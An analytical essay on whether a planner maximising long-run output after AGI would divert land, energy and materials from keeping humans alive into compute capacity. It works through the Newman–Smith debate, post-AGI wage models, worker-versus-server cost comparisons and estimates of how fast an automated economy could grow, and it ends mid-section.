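# Whether a Long-Run Planner Would Build Computing Capacity Instead of Keeping Humans Alive After AGI

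## The question and the argument behind it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do all the work humans can do, including physical work through robots. With AGI, machines could run farms, mines and factories without people, and could build more machines. People would still need food, housing, heat and light, which take land, energy and materials that could go into chip factories and power plants instead. Would someone who wanted as much output as possible in the long run make that switch and stop supporting people? Steve Newman, who writes a blog about AI, and the economist Noah Smith stated this question plainly and partly worked through it in a short email exchange in March 2024.

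### The emails of March 2024

The exchange began with *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, in which Smith (2024) granted that AI might one day beat people at every conceivable task. He thought most people could still keep good jobs because of comparative advantage (roughly, it makes sense to leave a task to a worse producer when the better one has something more valuable to do). Newman replied on his blog within days. In *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, he raised practical objections, such as the time it takes to explain a job to a person, and a more basic objection that, on strictly economic grounds, people might not be worth the resources needed to keep them alive.

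Newman then wrote to Smith directly. In *Conversation with Noah Smith*, he asked Smith to picture a "planetary overlord" who cares only about increasing material wealth, and asked why this overlord would not discard humanity and put all surplus into making more AIs. He called this building chip fabs (semiconductor factories), but he meant whatever mix of fabs, solar panels, mining robots and other equipment yields the most AI. He expected the investment to pay for itself fairly quickly, and he couldn't see why the overlord would scale it back to keep some people alive. A reprogrammed farm robot could help clear land for a fab, farmland could hold a solar farm, the materials that go into houses could go into robots, and the electricity that keeps people's lights on could power the construction.

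Economists would call the overlord a planner, an imagined decision-maker who allocates all resources to maximise a stated objective over time. A planner pays no wages and needs nobody's consent. Each year it divides output between consumption, which people eat, burn or wear out, and investment, which adds to the stock of capital, K. The share of output invested is the saving rate, s. Newman was interested in the capital he called capacity, the whole stock of equipment that turns energy into compute, from mines and power plants to fabs, data centres and robots. Compute is the computing work available per unit of time. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, a study of wages and growth under AGI, uses nearly the same definition: the number of computations an economy can perform per unit of time, given its chips and data centres.

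Newman's complaint was about opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative use of a resource. Smith had used the idea in favour of human workers, since AI time spent on a dull task can't be spent on a lucrative one. Newman applied it to the resources that feed the workers. If those resources could instead go into equipment that makes more equipment, the loss grows with time. For example, if capacity doubles every two years, using one unit of resources for housing this year leaves the planner with 2⁵ = 32 fewer units of capacity in ten years (own arithmetic, with an illustrative doubling time).

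Smith replied the same evening. He likened the overlord to a stock case from introductory economics in which one person is born owning everything and everyone else starves, and he added that this outcome is even Pareto optimal. Hammond (1997), in *The Efficiency Theorems and Market Failure*, defines a Pareto efficient allocation as one where no reform could make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. His example is a dictator who consumes everything except the minimum that keeps a group of slaves alive. Letting everyone else starve can also meet this definition, and so can feeding everybody, because cutting off the food would harm the people who eat it. Smith's remark is correct, but it doesn't answer Newman's question, since the overlord has to choose between two arrangements that can both be Pareto optimal.

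Smith told Newman that comparative advantage needs a producer-specific constraint, a limit that applies to only one kind of producer, as chip supply limits AI but not humans. While chips are scarce, he argued, the overlord can't get rid of people and use their energy for compute, because it has no spare chips to power. Newman replied that a planner with a long horizon would spend its resources on lifting that limit. "I don't know; that depends on technological considerations," Smith wrote. He had earlier mentioned one of these, the rising cost of each new generation of fab. Newman objected that if the newest kind ever became unaffordable, the world could presumably keep building the previous kind, and Smith agreed.

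From there Smith moved to policy, and Newman drew up a summary, which Smith accepted on 28 March:

1. If some natural constraint stops us from efficiently putting resources into ever more AIs, comparative advantage applies and there should be plenty of work for people.
2. An artificial constraint, such as a limit on the energy that goes to data centres, would have the same result.
3. A society could instead distribute wealth, for example by nationalising natural resources. People might not find conventional jobs, but they would not need them.
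4. If none of this happens, a possibly large part of the population falls into poverty, though this should be quite avoidable.

Smith added that the last point holds only if AI replaces all human skills. If some skills remain unique to humans, people stay valuable without any of the other remedies. Newman said he did not expect a serious natural constraint to arise in practice.

The agreement is narrow because it consists of conditionals, and Smith never said which condition he expected to hold. Most of it also no longer concerns the overlord. A society might limit data centres or share out wealth for the sake of its members, but a planner who cared only about material wealth would have no reason to do either. Only the natural constraint bears on the overlord, and Smith had said he didn't know about that.

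### Newman's case in five premises

Newman was writing emails, so his case takes some reconstruction. It seems to need all of the following:

1. The planner values only long-run output.
2. Human work is worth less to the planner than human upkeep costs.
3. The planner can turn what sustains humans into capacity.
4. Capacity pays back quickly and compounds.
5. No other bottleneck makes the diverted resources useless.

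The premise about the planner's values is easy to miss because it is part of Newman's description of the overlord. Planners in economics usually maximise welfare, which depends on what people consume, so they have to weigh consumption now against consumption later. They do this using ρ, the yearly rate at which they discount later welfare, and η, the rate at which extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Newman's overlord is a special case that places no value on consumption in itself and gives almost all the weight to the far future. Its objective doesn't include anyone's survival, so people matter to it only as workers and as an expense.

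Let C be that expense, the yearly cost of sustaining humans. The second premise compares C with the value of what humans produce, and it does not require human work to be worthless. Under Restrepo's definition of AGI, compute can feasibly do every kind of work but stays scarce, so a person who does a job still saves the economy some compute. If that saving is worth more than the person's upkeep, food for workers is an input like diesel for a tractor, and feeding them adds to K. Otherwise the food is consumption, which the overlord does not value. A strict maximiser considers only which is larger, not by how much, so "humans would be cheap to keep" is not by itself an answer to Newman.

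The planner might convert a resource successfully and still gain nothing from it. Suppose it covers a wheat field with solar panels. If fabs can't make chips any faster, the new electricity has nothing to run, and the planner has given up the wheat for no extra compute. Chip-making would then be a bottleneck, an input whose slow growth holds back the growth of everything else. Smith relies on this possibility in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, arguing that the bottlenecks in chip-making are specific to compute and that no one can shift them between making chips and supporting people, as they could with energy. Newman replied in the emails that investment would eventually widen the bottleneck, since the overlord would put its resources wherever the shortage was.

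Two quantities make the claim about payback precise. The payback time of a piece of capital is how long it takes to produce enough to replace itself and all the inputs it used. The maximum growth rate, g*, is the fastest rate at which an economy can expand if it reinvests everything it produces (s = 1). Newman gave no figure for either, saying only "fairly quickly." His overlord may not need a quick payback, however, because with a long enough horizon and no discounting, even slow compounding eventually outweighs any fixed sum the overlord could have gained by waiting. Speed matters much more to a planner with a positive ρ, who will not wait indefinitely for the return.

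### What is optimal, what a market pays, what will happen

Newman asked what a planner would find optimal, while Smith's essay was about what a market would pay people to do. Both also wrote at times about what will happen. Evidence on one of these three questions can be nearly useless for answering the others.

Restrepo shows that, in the long run, a market wage cannot exceed the opportunity cost of the compute needed to reproduce the person's work. Wages stay positive and are on average higher than before AGI, while labour's share of total income goes to zero. This result doesn't settle whether a planner would keep humans alive, because the model takes the growth of compute as given. Compute grows at the same rate however much people eat, so the model includes no choice between producing more food and building more chip factories.

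Market outcomes also depend on who owns what. Coles and Hammond (1993), in *Walrasian Equilibrium without Survival*, modeled an economy of farmers who have the same skills and tastes and differ only in how much land they own. In one case they solve, there is too little land to employ everyone and some farmers own none. The wage settles at exactly what a landless worker needs to survive, and the landless who find no work starve. Every market clears and the result is Pareto efficient. Redistributing land or money, or paying everyone a subsidy out of an income tax, can save them all whenever it is physically possible to feed everyone, but food subsidies do not help. The number of deaths therefore depends on how property is distributed, even with the same land and farming methods. A planner already controls everything, so its answer depends on its objective and the technology, not on who owns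 what.

Smith's main reason for optimism about what will actually happen was political. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, he wrote that most governments would probably limit AI's use of energy or tax its owners, because societies seem not to allow a few people to own everything while the rest die. Newman welcomed this hope in his blog post, *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, but pointed out that it is no longer an economic argument. He was right, and the political claim is also shakier than Smith made it sound. A few lines earlier, Smith himself had cited the growing of cash crops in India in the late 1800s, which is thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions, as a case where markets moved resources away from the people who needed them. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he added a preface closer to Newman's worry. He wrote that the economic danger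 is less that AI takes all the jobs than that it takes the land and energy, and he asked readers to see the essay as a case for some legal limit on data centres.

No one allocates all of the world's resources today, so the planner's optimum is not a forecast. The planner's reasoning would describe real events only if some person, institution or AI gained that much control, or if competition pushed many separate owners to act as such a planner would.

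### Staying alive, having a job, living well

Smith set out to show that people could keep well-paid work, and Newman asked whether an overlord would keep them alive at all, which may be why the two talked past each other at first. Either outcome is possible without the other. The third of their agreed points describes people who live comfortably without jobs. *On comparative advantage and AGI* considers the opposite case, in which the labour market clears at a wage below subsistence, so work is available but nobody can live on it. The same essay notes that people still keep horses, largely for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car, and that no economic law guarantees as many jobs as there are people who want one.

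A low wage also doesn't measure what a person's life is worth. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) treats it as a category error to infer that people lose worth when they lose wages, and proposes that their claims on what AI produces should not depend wholly on employment. This would not change the overlord's decision, because the overlord values only output. A planner with a broader objective might see no use for human labour and still choose to support everyone.

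The cost of that support, C, depends on the standard of living. Subsistence cost is the resources needed to keep a person alive, which Coles and Hammond model as a fixed minimum of food. A good standard of living takes far more, so a person's work might cover subsistence but fall well short of paying for a comfortable life. Newman spoke of feeding, clothing and housing people, which is closer to subsistence, while the jobs in Smith's essay were meant to pay for a good deal more.

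## What human work is worth when machines can do everything

Newman's second premise, that people produce less than they cost, depends on how much output the overlord loses when a worker disappears. Economists call that loss the worker's marginal product. In a competitive market the wage equals the marginal product, so a model of wages after AGI is also a model of that loss.

### Comparative advantage and the horses

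In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith supposes that one gigaflop of compute can handle a one-hour medical appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor's appointment is worth $200. The AI is five times better at medicine, but the same compute could earn $2,000 doing electrical engineering, so using it for the appointment gives up $1,000. Total value is highest when the AI does the engineering and the human doctor sees the patient, which yields $2,200 (own arithmetic).

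Some technologists told Smith that compute would become so cheap that comparative advantage would no longer matter. He answered that no amount of abundance would remove it, because more AI makes society richer, a richer society demands more from AI, and that demand raises the opportunity cost of using AI on anything but its most valuable task.

Smith is right that AI will always have better and worse uses. But comparative advantage depends only on ratios, so it doesn't guarantee a wage high enough to buy food. If we divide every figure in his example by a hundred, AI engineering is worth $20 an hour, AI appointments $10 and human appointments $2. The human should still see the patients, but would earn at most $2 an hour.

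Smith also described an exception that fits the overlord better than the rule does. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but their numbers still collapsed once motor vehicles arrived because they competed with other capital for scarce inputs. They needed urban land for stables and a lot of human time and effort, both of which had become more profitable elsewhere. Food was less important, since calories were getting cheaper. Smith thought people and AI would compete for energy. If more energy were all it took to make more compute, it could make economic sense to starve people and build AI. Smith published this argument, which is very nearly Newman's, before Newman emailed him.

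When Smith reposted the essay in 2026, he complained that most readers had taken him to promise good jobs for everyone no matter how capable AI became. He wrote that he had claimed only that such jobs are possible, for example if compute stays scarce or the law restricts data centres. The overlord would not restrict its own data centres, so only scarce compute could make such jobs possible under its rule.

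### How wages can fall below subsistence

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay for the research institute Epoch AI, argued that comparative advantage is compatible with arbitrarily low pay. His model is a production function, a formula for how much an economy makes from its inputs:

Y = A·L^a·K^b·W^c, with a + b + c = 1

Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour and K is capital. W is land, which stands for any essential resource that investment cannot increase. Each exponent measures how strongly output responds to an input. Because AGI can do any job, every AGI adds to L just as another person would. The wage is the extra output from one more worker, which is aY/L.

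If machines fill the economy so that L and K both grow by a factor m, while technology and land stay the same, the wage changes by a factor of m^(−c). If c is 0.1, a thousandfold expansion roughly halves the wage and a millionfold expansion cuts it to a quarter (own arithmetic, with an illustrative value of c). Doubling A would undo the halving, so the effect looks rather mild.

It looks much worse for someone who has to buy food, because food takes land. In Barnett's formula the yearly rent on a unit of land is cY/W, so a year's wage can rent (a/c)·(W/L) units of land (own derivation). Technology and capital cancel out, so if L grows a thousandfold, a worker can afford a thousandth as much land as before, however advanced technology has become. Better farming would let people live off smaller plots, but only up to a point. Barnett describes the same outcome, in which a large enough population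 of AGIs bids up the price of land until a person's wage no longer buys enough to eat. This can happen even though comparative advantage still holds and people keep doing the work they are relatively least bad at.

In an economy with only human workers, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because some workers die and the resulting labour shortage pushes pay back up. Barnett points out that AGI removes this limit, since machines can replace the workers who die. The lowest sustainable wage is then the cost of running an AGI, which could be far below the cost of feeding a human.

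He does not expect this to happen immediately, although he sees some early danger if AGIs multiply faster than the railways and factories they need to work with. More AGIs would also do more research, which might raise A quickly enough to lift wages for many years. But technology must eventually reach physical limits. Growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, the shortage of land has the larger effect on wages.

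Barnett guessed that human wages had a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence before 2045 and a 2 in 3 chance before 2125. These figures are his judgement, not results from the model. He also allowed for laws that protect human workers and for customers who prefer to deal with a person. The overlord has no such laws or preferences, so Barnett's reasoning implies worse odds for its workers than for workers in a market. He noted that he was predicting wages, not starvation, because people can have other income. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) later made this point at more length.

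### When wages rise instead

Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford University, took up the same question two weeks after Barnett in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* (2025). Wages might rise, stall or fall, he argued, and people with strong opinions often haven't noticed which assumption their answer depends on. Part of it is returns to scale, meaning whether output doubles when labour and capital both double. It might less than double because land runs short, or more than double because a larger economy can specialise more. The answer also depends on how closely machines substitute for people. Even machines that can produce everything alone might still make a nearby human somewhat more productive. His results for a large stock of machines look like this:

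| When labour and capital double, output... | Machines still help people a little | Machines substitute perfectly for people |
|---|---|---|
| less than doubles | unclear | wages fall |
| doubles | wages rise | unclear |
| more than doubles | wages rise | wages rise |

Barnett's long-run forecast belongs in the top right cell. In the cell below it, output is Y = A·K + B·L, where A and B are the productivities of capital and labour, and the wage is B however many machines there are. This contradicts a common intuition that nobody will hire a person at a decent wage if a robot does the same work for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. Trammell replies that a kilowatt-hour that can do a person's work is worth a lot, so the owners of power plants will charge a lot for it.

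The wage in this case stays flat. Trammell works out its level in a version where capital can become either robots or equipment, and both people and robots use the equipment. The less capital a robot takes to build, the lower the wage. With an exponent of one third on equipment, cutting the capital needed per robot to a tenth divides the wage by about 2.2 (my calculation from his formula).

Other attempts to estimate the wage level have not gone well. Smith updated his essay to recommend a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages collapse, though not to zero, when machines take over the last human task. Trammell argues that their estimate of where wages settle depends on an arbitrary choice about which parameter to hold fixed, and he says Korinek confirmed to him that nothing in particular justifies it. The wage level therefore has to be estimated from facts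 about what machines cost, and it could still be low.

Trammell also found that wages can fall even without a shortage of land. Some capital, such as a tractor with a driver's seat, makes people more productive, and other capital produces without them. If technology mostly improves the second kind, owners earn more by moving capital there, which leaves people with fewer tools. With an exponent of one third on the capital that people use, a hundredfold improvement in production without people cuts the wage to a tenth, unless workers' own technology also improves (own arithmetic). A tenfold improvement in workers' technology would just cancel the fall. The overlord would move capital in the same way, so this reason for low wages fully applies to it.

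In the comments, Barnett said that Trammell's conditions for falling wages were almost the same as his own, and Trammell replied that he might be the more pessimistic of the two because of the movement of capital. They differ on how much land matters. Natural resources now receive a small share of income, and Trammell thinks it reasonable to ignore them as long as the economy stays fairly close to today's. Newman's overlord wants to move as far from today's economy as it can, which favours Barnett's assumption. In their survey of the wider literature, Trammell and Korinek identify the same unknowns: returns to scale, the importance of natural resources and the direction of technical change.

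### A worker is worth the compute they save

Restrepo reaches a more definite result by measuring workers in compute. For each kind of work, he asks how many units of compute it takes to replicate what one person does. AGI makes that number finite for every kind of work.

He then separates bottleneck work from supplementary work. An economy must do ever more bottleneck work to keep growing, and if it doesn't, that work becomes infinitely valuable. Energy and food production are likely examples. Supplementary work, perhaps hospitality or the arts, can stay at a fixed amount without holding back growth. As compute expands, leaving any bottleneck entirely to a fixed number of people would hold back growth, so machines end up doing at least part of every bottleneck job.

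This seems to contradict the textbook advice that AI and humans should each specialise. Restrepo replies that full specialisation was never a general rule. When a very large country (here, the data centres) trades with a small one, the large country can produce both goods, and its costs then set their relative price.

Once machines share every bottleneck job, an extra worker simply frees the compute that would otherwise have done the work. Suppose drafting contracts takes 5 units of compute per worker and repairing pipes takes 20. Someone who can do both should repair pipes. If a unit of compute adds $100 a year to output, that person adds $2,000 (invented numbers). In the simplest case, where every kind of work is a bottleneck, output becomes

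Y = A·(Q + H)

where Q is the economy's compute, H is all human work converted into units of compute, and A is now the output from one unit of compute. Before AGI, people and machines could multiply each other's contributions. Now the two just add up. A wage converges to A times the compute the worker saves. People who do supplementary work that machines have left alone earn less than this, because if they cost more, it would pay to automate them.

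Wages that never fall to zero support part of Smith's argument. But Smith also wrote that AI's opportunity cost would keep rising without limit as AI produced more. In Restrepo's model, the value of each unit of compute settles at a constant, and it falls toward that constant if the supply of compute limits automation. Total income from compute grows without limit, but the wage depends on the value per unit.

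Restrepo's proof that AGI does not lower total wages uses an imaginary "no-AGI zone". A small, representative group of workers moves there and produces as people did before AGI, making as much as they used to. The rest of the economy loses output worth their current wages. An efficient economy cannot gain from such a move, so their current wages must be at least as high as their old ones.

The zone works only if it needs nothing but labour. If it also needs farmland, it has to take the land from an economy that now has much better uses for it, and the proof fails. Restrepo acknowledges this but expects the damage to be limited, partly because AGI would also help expand the supply of land and energy. He notes that wages and income from land taken together would still rise. He and Barnett disagree about average wages only because Barnett's model includes fixed land and Restrepo's doesn't. Higher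 income from land is reassuring for people who own some, but the overlord owns all of it, so higher rents give it no reason to keep anyone alive.

The result also concerns total wages. One person's skills may take a lot of compute to replicate and another's very little, and the overlord can decide about each person separately. How quickly wages change depends on what holds automation back. If it is compute, wages adjust gradually. If the algorithms come late and compute is already plentiful, automating the last task a group can do makes its wage drop at once.

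### The break-even test

Restrepo's wage makes it possible to put numbers on the second premise. Let p be the price of the hardware that replaces one worker, T its life in years and e its yearly electricity cost. If N people share the total upkeep C, one of them costs C/N. Ignoring interest for the moment, the overlord keeps a worker only if the replacement would cost more:

p/T + e > C/N

For a worked example, take a server with eight AI chips that performs 30 PFLOP/s (a PFLOP/s is 10^15 operations per second). Assume that it costs $425,000 including its share of the building, cooling, power supply and networking, and that it draws 12 kilowatts. How much compute matches a human brain is very uncertain, but a common central estimate, from a 2020 report by Joseph Carlsmith for Open Philanthropy, is 1 PFLOP/s. People work about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so running around the clock,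 0.23 PFLOP/s is enough to replace one worker. For a desk job this gives (own arithmetic):

- Hardware: $425,000 × 0.23 ÷ 30 ≈ $3,300 per worker.
- Hardware per year, over an assumed life of five years: about $650.
- Electricity: about 810 kilowatt-hours a year, or $80 at an assumed $0.10 per kilowatt-hour.
- Total: about $730 a year.

The extreme poverty line is a natural yardstick for upkeep. The World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025) puts it at $3.00 a day in 2021 prices, adjusted for differences in the cost of living between countries. This is the median of the national poverty lines of 23 low-income countries, and those lines typically cover basic food, clothing and shelter. According to Мінфін's *Світовий банк пояснив, чому рівень крайньої бідності $3 досі необхідний* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on a more recent World Bank article, the line now comes to $8,100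 a year for a household of six, or $1,350 per person.

On these numbers the desk worker fails, because the server costs a little over half as much as keeping someone at the extreme poverty line. People can survive on less than that, since Мінфін also reports that about 826 million people live below the line. The prices behind the line also include a good deal of human labour, which AGI would make cheaper, but so do the prices of servers.

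Manual workers do better because replacing them takes a robot as well as compute. Suppose a robot costs $30,000, lasts five years, works around the clock and draws 1 kilowatt. Covering one person's hours would then cost about $1,370 a year for a share of the robot, plus $200 for electricity. With compute, the total comes to around $2,300 a year, well above the poverty line, so the overlord would keep the manual worker until the price of a robot drops to about $9,000 (own arithmetic).

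None of these results is robust, because everything scales with the estimate of brain-equivalent compute. Carlsmith's plausible range spans four orders of magnitude, and for a desk job it gives the following (own arithmetic):

| Compute to match a brain (operations per second) | Hardware per worker | Yearly cost, with electricity | Cheaper at $1,350 upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | $33 | $7 | server |
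| 10^14 | $330 | $73 | server |
| 10^15 | $3,300 | $730 | server |
| 10^16 | $33,000 | $7,300 | human |
| 10^17 | $330,000 | $73,000 | human |

The break-even point is about 1.8 × 10^15, less than twice the central estimate. Restrepo cites a range of 10^16 to 10^18 for the brain, at which workers easily exceed the break-even point and could even live fairly well. But an AI need not work the way a brain does. If it can do a particular job with a hundredth of the compute, the person in that job is worth a hundredth as much to the overlord. So the central estimate favours the server but does not establish the second premise.

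Human work would be worth more while compute is scarce, because scarce compute is worth more than it costs to produce. Restrepo cites a 2023 estimate that all the world's computers could perform about 10^21 operations per second. At 10^15 per brain, that could replace about 4.4 million full-time workers. The stock has grown since, but even a hundredfold increase would cover only 440 million workers, out of several billion (own arithmetic). If AGI arrived in such a world, each worker would free compute that the overlord badly wanted for other uses, and that compute would be worth far more than $730 a year. How long people would benefit depends on how fast the overlord could build more chips.

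The second is the interest left out above. The capital spent on a server could have grown elsewhere at up to the maximum growth rate g*. If g* is 30% a year, recovering both the server's price and the forgone growth over five years raises the cost of replacing a desk worker from $730 to about $1,340, level with the poverty line. At 50%, the cost is about $1,860 (own calculation, assuming continuous compounding and otherwise unchanged prices). The faster capacity compounds, the more a unit of saved compute is worth, so Newman's fourth premise works against his second.

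Old and sick people who don't work save the overlord no compute, so they can't cover their upkeep whatever the wage is. Neither can children, unless the overlord counts their future work, and even then high growth makes raising them a much worse investment. Raising a child to 18 at the poverty line costs $24,300 in total. If that money had gone into capital growing at 30% a year, it would have become about $990,000 by the child's eighteenth birthday (own arithmetic). At the same growth rate, a desk worker only just breaks even. An overlord that found adults worth feeding might therefore keep them for as long as they could work and raise nobody to replace them.

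## How quickly automated industry can pay for itself

Newman's fourth premise is that capacity pays for itself quickly, but the growth rates of 30% and 50% used to price the overlord's server were only illustrations. Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, has since tried to calculate the rate from government data. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), he concludes that a fully automated economy could double in about a year with no new technology beyond AGI.

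### How fast an economy can copy itself

A stock that grows continuously at a steady rate g doubles in ln 2 / g years, or roughly 0.69/g. At g = 0.56 a year, it doubles in about 1.2 years. After one year it is 1.75 times as large, not 1.56 times, because growth compounds within the year (own arithmetic).

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the maximum, g*, for an economy that makes everything it needs from its own products. Two goods, machines and energy, are enough to show how it works. Suppose that some machines work in a workshop, the rest generate energy, and nothing wears out:

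- A workshop machine can build 10 machines a year.
- Building a machine takes 1 unit of energy.
- A generating machine produces 1.25 units of energy a year, but digging up its fuel uses 0.25, which leaves 1.

With unlimited energy, a workshop machine would build another machine in about five weeks. But running it at full speed takes the energy from ten generating machines. Those eleven machines build ten more each year, so the growth rate g* is 10/11, or about 0.91 per year, and the economy doubles in about nine months (own arithmetic). No other split between workshop and generating machines gives faster growth. For example, with two in the workshop and nine generating, there is only enough energy to build nine new machines a year.

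If the workshop machines become twice as fast, each one needs twenty generators, and those 21 machines build 20 more a year. That raises g* only slightly, to 0.95. Doubling the net output of the generators instead raises g* to 1.67, because six machines can then do the work that took eleven.

Energy limits growth because a generating machine takes a year to produce the energy used to build it. Even infinitely fast workshops couldn't raise g* above 1. *The AI Industrial Explosion* later applies the same rule to solar panels. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 a day, it needs ten days to produce the energy used to make it. That caps the growth rate of any economy that runs on such panels, even if everything else is free.

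A real economy has hundreds of goods, so Binder writes the condition with matrices:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists each industry's yearly output. Ax is what the industries use up in production, such as steel and electricity, Dx is the equipment needed to replace what wears out, and gBx is the new equipment needed to grow at rate g. The maximum growth rate, g*, is the highest g at which some mix of industries can satisfy the equation. The equation leaves out household consumption, so s = 1 and none of the output goes to feeding people.

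### Binder's estimate from American data

The numbers come from the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. The latest detailed tables cover 2017. Other official statistics show how much equipment each industry holds, how fast it wears out and how many hours a week it runs.

Binder then replaced all the workers. In his model, each industry buys computing services in proportion to its wage bill, along with robot bodies for its manual work. A robot body costs $30,000, and he uses Carlsmith's central estimate for the compute that matches a brain. The yearly growth rate depends heavily on how hard the equipment works:

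| Use of equipment | g* if labour were free | g* with robots and compute | g* if robots and compute cost ten times more | Doubling time with robots and compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in factories today | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 1.2 years |
| Full capacity during existing shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.97 years |
| Round the clock, with stops for maintenance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.88 years |
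| Every hour of every week | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 | 0.55 years |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall somewhere between the last two rows, because machines still need to cool down and cutting tools get blunt. In the "ten times more" column, robot bodies cost ten times as much and replacing a person takes ten times the compute. Even then, the economy doubles in 2.1 years with equipment used as it is today.

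He assumes that equipment wears out at the same yearly rate however many hours it runs. If wear rose in proportion to use, round-the-clock growth would be about 2.5 percentage points lower and the nonstop-use figure about 9 points lower. Neither correction changes the overall conclusion much.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, a shorter version for general readers, Binder (2026) points out that Wassily Leontief, who invented input-output tables, used them in 1945 to project America's steel needs for 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. This gives some reason to trust the tables, but Leontief was projecting an economy of roughly the same shape. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, machinery goes from 1% of output to 17% and construction from 5% to 20%. The tables describe how industries operate at today's proportions, and nobody has run an economy anywhere near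 the new ones. Tables for other rich countries give similar growth rates, so the result doesn't depend on using American data.

The series was also posted on a forum, and no journal has peer-reviewed it. Binder says he wrote the appendices with heavy AI assistance and that they are less polished than the main text. In May 2026 he revised his assumptions about robots and compute, which moderately lowered the growth rates. The core method is standard and the data are public, so others can check the main result, which probably deserves more trust than the finer details.

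Newman's overlord wants AI, but it would build a lot of machinery first. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains this with the turnpike theorem from growth theory. A planner with a long enough horizon should first build the mix of goods that grows fastest, whatever good it ultimately wants, and switch to that good near the end. Data centres make up only about 0.5% of output in the fastest-growing mix, so an overlord with a long horizon would spend most of its time building steelworks and machine-tool plants, and would cover the planet with chips only later.

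### Why a robot pays back in weeks and the economy doesn't

At $30 an hour, a robot that works almost nonstop does about $260,000 worth of work a year, so at a price of $30,000 it pays for itself in about six weeks. Binder estimates that a server pays for itself in about a week, but the figures in his appendix suggest about two and a half weeks for a $425,000 server that replaces 130 workers earning $70,000 a year each (own arithmetic).

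Even if robots repay their cost in six weeks, the economy needs a year to double, because these payback times are based on today's wages. An hour of work is worth $30 now because workers are scarce and nobody can manufacture more of them. Once robots are plentiful, one more robot adds much less, because it also needs steel, machine tools and a building to work in. Like the workshop machines in the two-good example, robots copy themselves very quickly when someone else supplies everything they use.

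Robots and data centres account for only about 2% of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy, which is why free labour would raise its growth rate, g*, only from 0.56 to 0.61. Most of the effort goes into equipment and structures, which take far longer to produce their own value. A six-week payback is good evidence that a company would want to buy robots today, but it doesn't mean that an overlord could double its capacity in six weeks.

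The same reasoning explains why the present economy, with the same factories, grows so slowly. Binder notes that many more factories would be useless today without people to staff them. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most investment replaces worn-out equipment.

### Waiting for buildings

A half-finished factory produces nothing, and the faster an economy grows, the more it loses by waiting. Suppose that all new capital takes L years to start working. If the economy would grow at rate r without the delay, its actual rate g satisfies

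g = r·e^(−gL)

because the equipment that starts work today comes from the smaller output of L years ago. With r = 0.79 and a delay of six months, g comes to 0.59 (own arithmetic). Binder's full model gives 0.58 for the same delay, so the simple formula captures most of what is going on.

If equipment starts working immediately and only structures are delayed, Binder finds that the growth rate under round-the-clock operation falls from 0.79 per year to 0.68 with a six-month delay, 0.60 with a one-year delay and 0.49 with a two-year delay. At 0.49, the economy still doubles in 1.4 years.

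Construction adds a delay of about half the building time, because builders use the materials gradually and add the last ones just before the factory is finished. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Binder thinks robot crews could cut this to between three and six months. His conclusion doesn't depend on that, because his figures already allow for the six-month to one-year delay from ordinary construction.

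Suppose structures take six months to build, equipment takes one month, and mining and energy become costlier. The annual growth rate g* is then 0.59 if this capital runs around the clock and 0.45 if it is used as much as it is today, so the economy doubles in 1.2 or 1.5 years. These figures seem better for the overlord to plan with than the headline ones, though shortages of particular inputs such as chips could slow growth further.

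### Old methods, new growth

All of this assumes that robots do exactly what American workers did in 2017, in the same factories. Binder thinks this understates the growth rate. In the third part of his series, he allows other production methods, but only ones that exist now or existed in the past. His central estimate of g* then rises to between 1 and 2 a year, which means the economy doubles every four to eight months.

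Some of the gain comes from leaving out what human workers need. An automated mine doesn't need offices, a payroll department or trucks with a driver's cab. Binder is more confident about this change than about the others, and this change and shorter construction delays are enough to give a g* of 0.88. It also affects Newman's second premise, since an overlord that employs people has to provide workplace equipment, such as desks and cabs, as well as food and housing.

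Other gains come from running every plant closer to the standard of the best ones, using more robot labour in place of other machinery, and building cheaper equipment that doesn't last as long. Durability is mostly wasted at these growth rates because the economy would grow more than a billionfold over a machine's 30-year life, so the machine would provide nearly all of its service when it was a negligible part of the economy. Together, all these changes give a g* of about 1.3 to 1.4.

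Older production methods add still more. By Binder's figures, if labour were free, the American economy of 1947 could have copied itself more than twice as fast as the economy of 2017. Over those seventy years, manufacturers bought more machinery to save on workers, which made sense while workers were expensive. With cheap robots, a 1940s steel mill that needs many workers becomes a better investment than a modern one that needs few workers but much more equipment. For the 97 industries he could compare across the decades, Binder selects the best methods from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. His highest figures, between 1.7 and 1.8, combine this choice of methods with most of the other changes.

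The evidence is weaker for the faster estimates. The historical tables contain real data, but comparing a machine from 1987 with one from 2017 requires a price index. For cheaper equipment, the AI model Claude estimated how far engineers could simplify each type, and Binder says no measurements support those estimates. Four to eight months is a reasonable guess for a well-run robot economy, but the one-year figure has much firmer support.

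### From robot factories to nanotechnology

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, estimated a similar starting speed a year earlier but went much further. It describes three stages.

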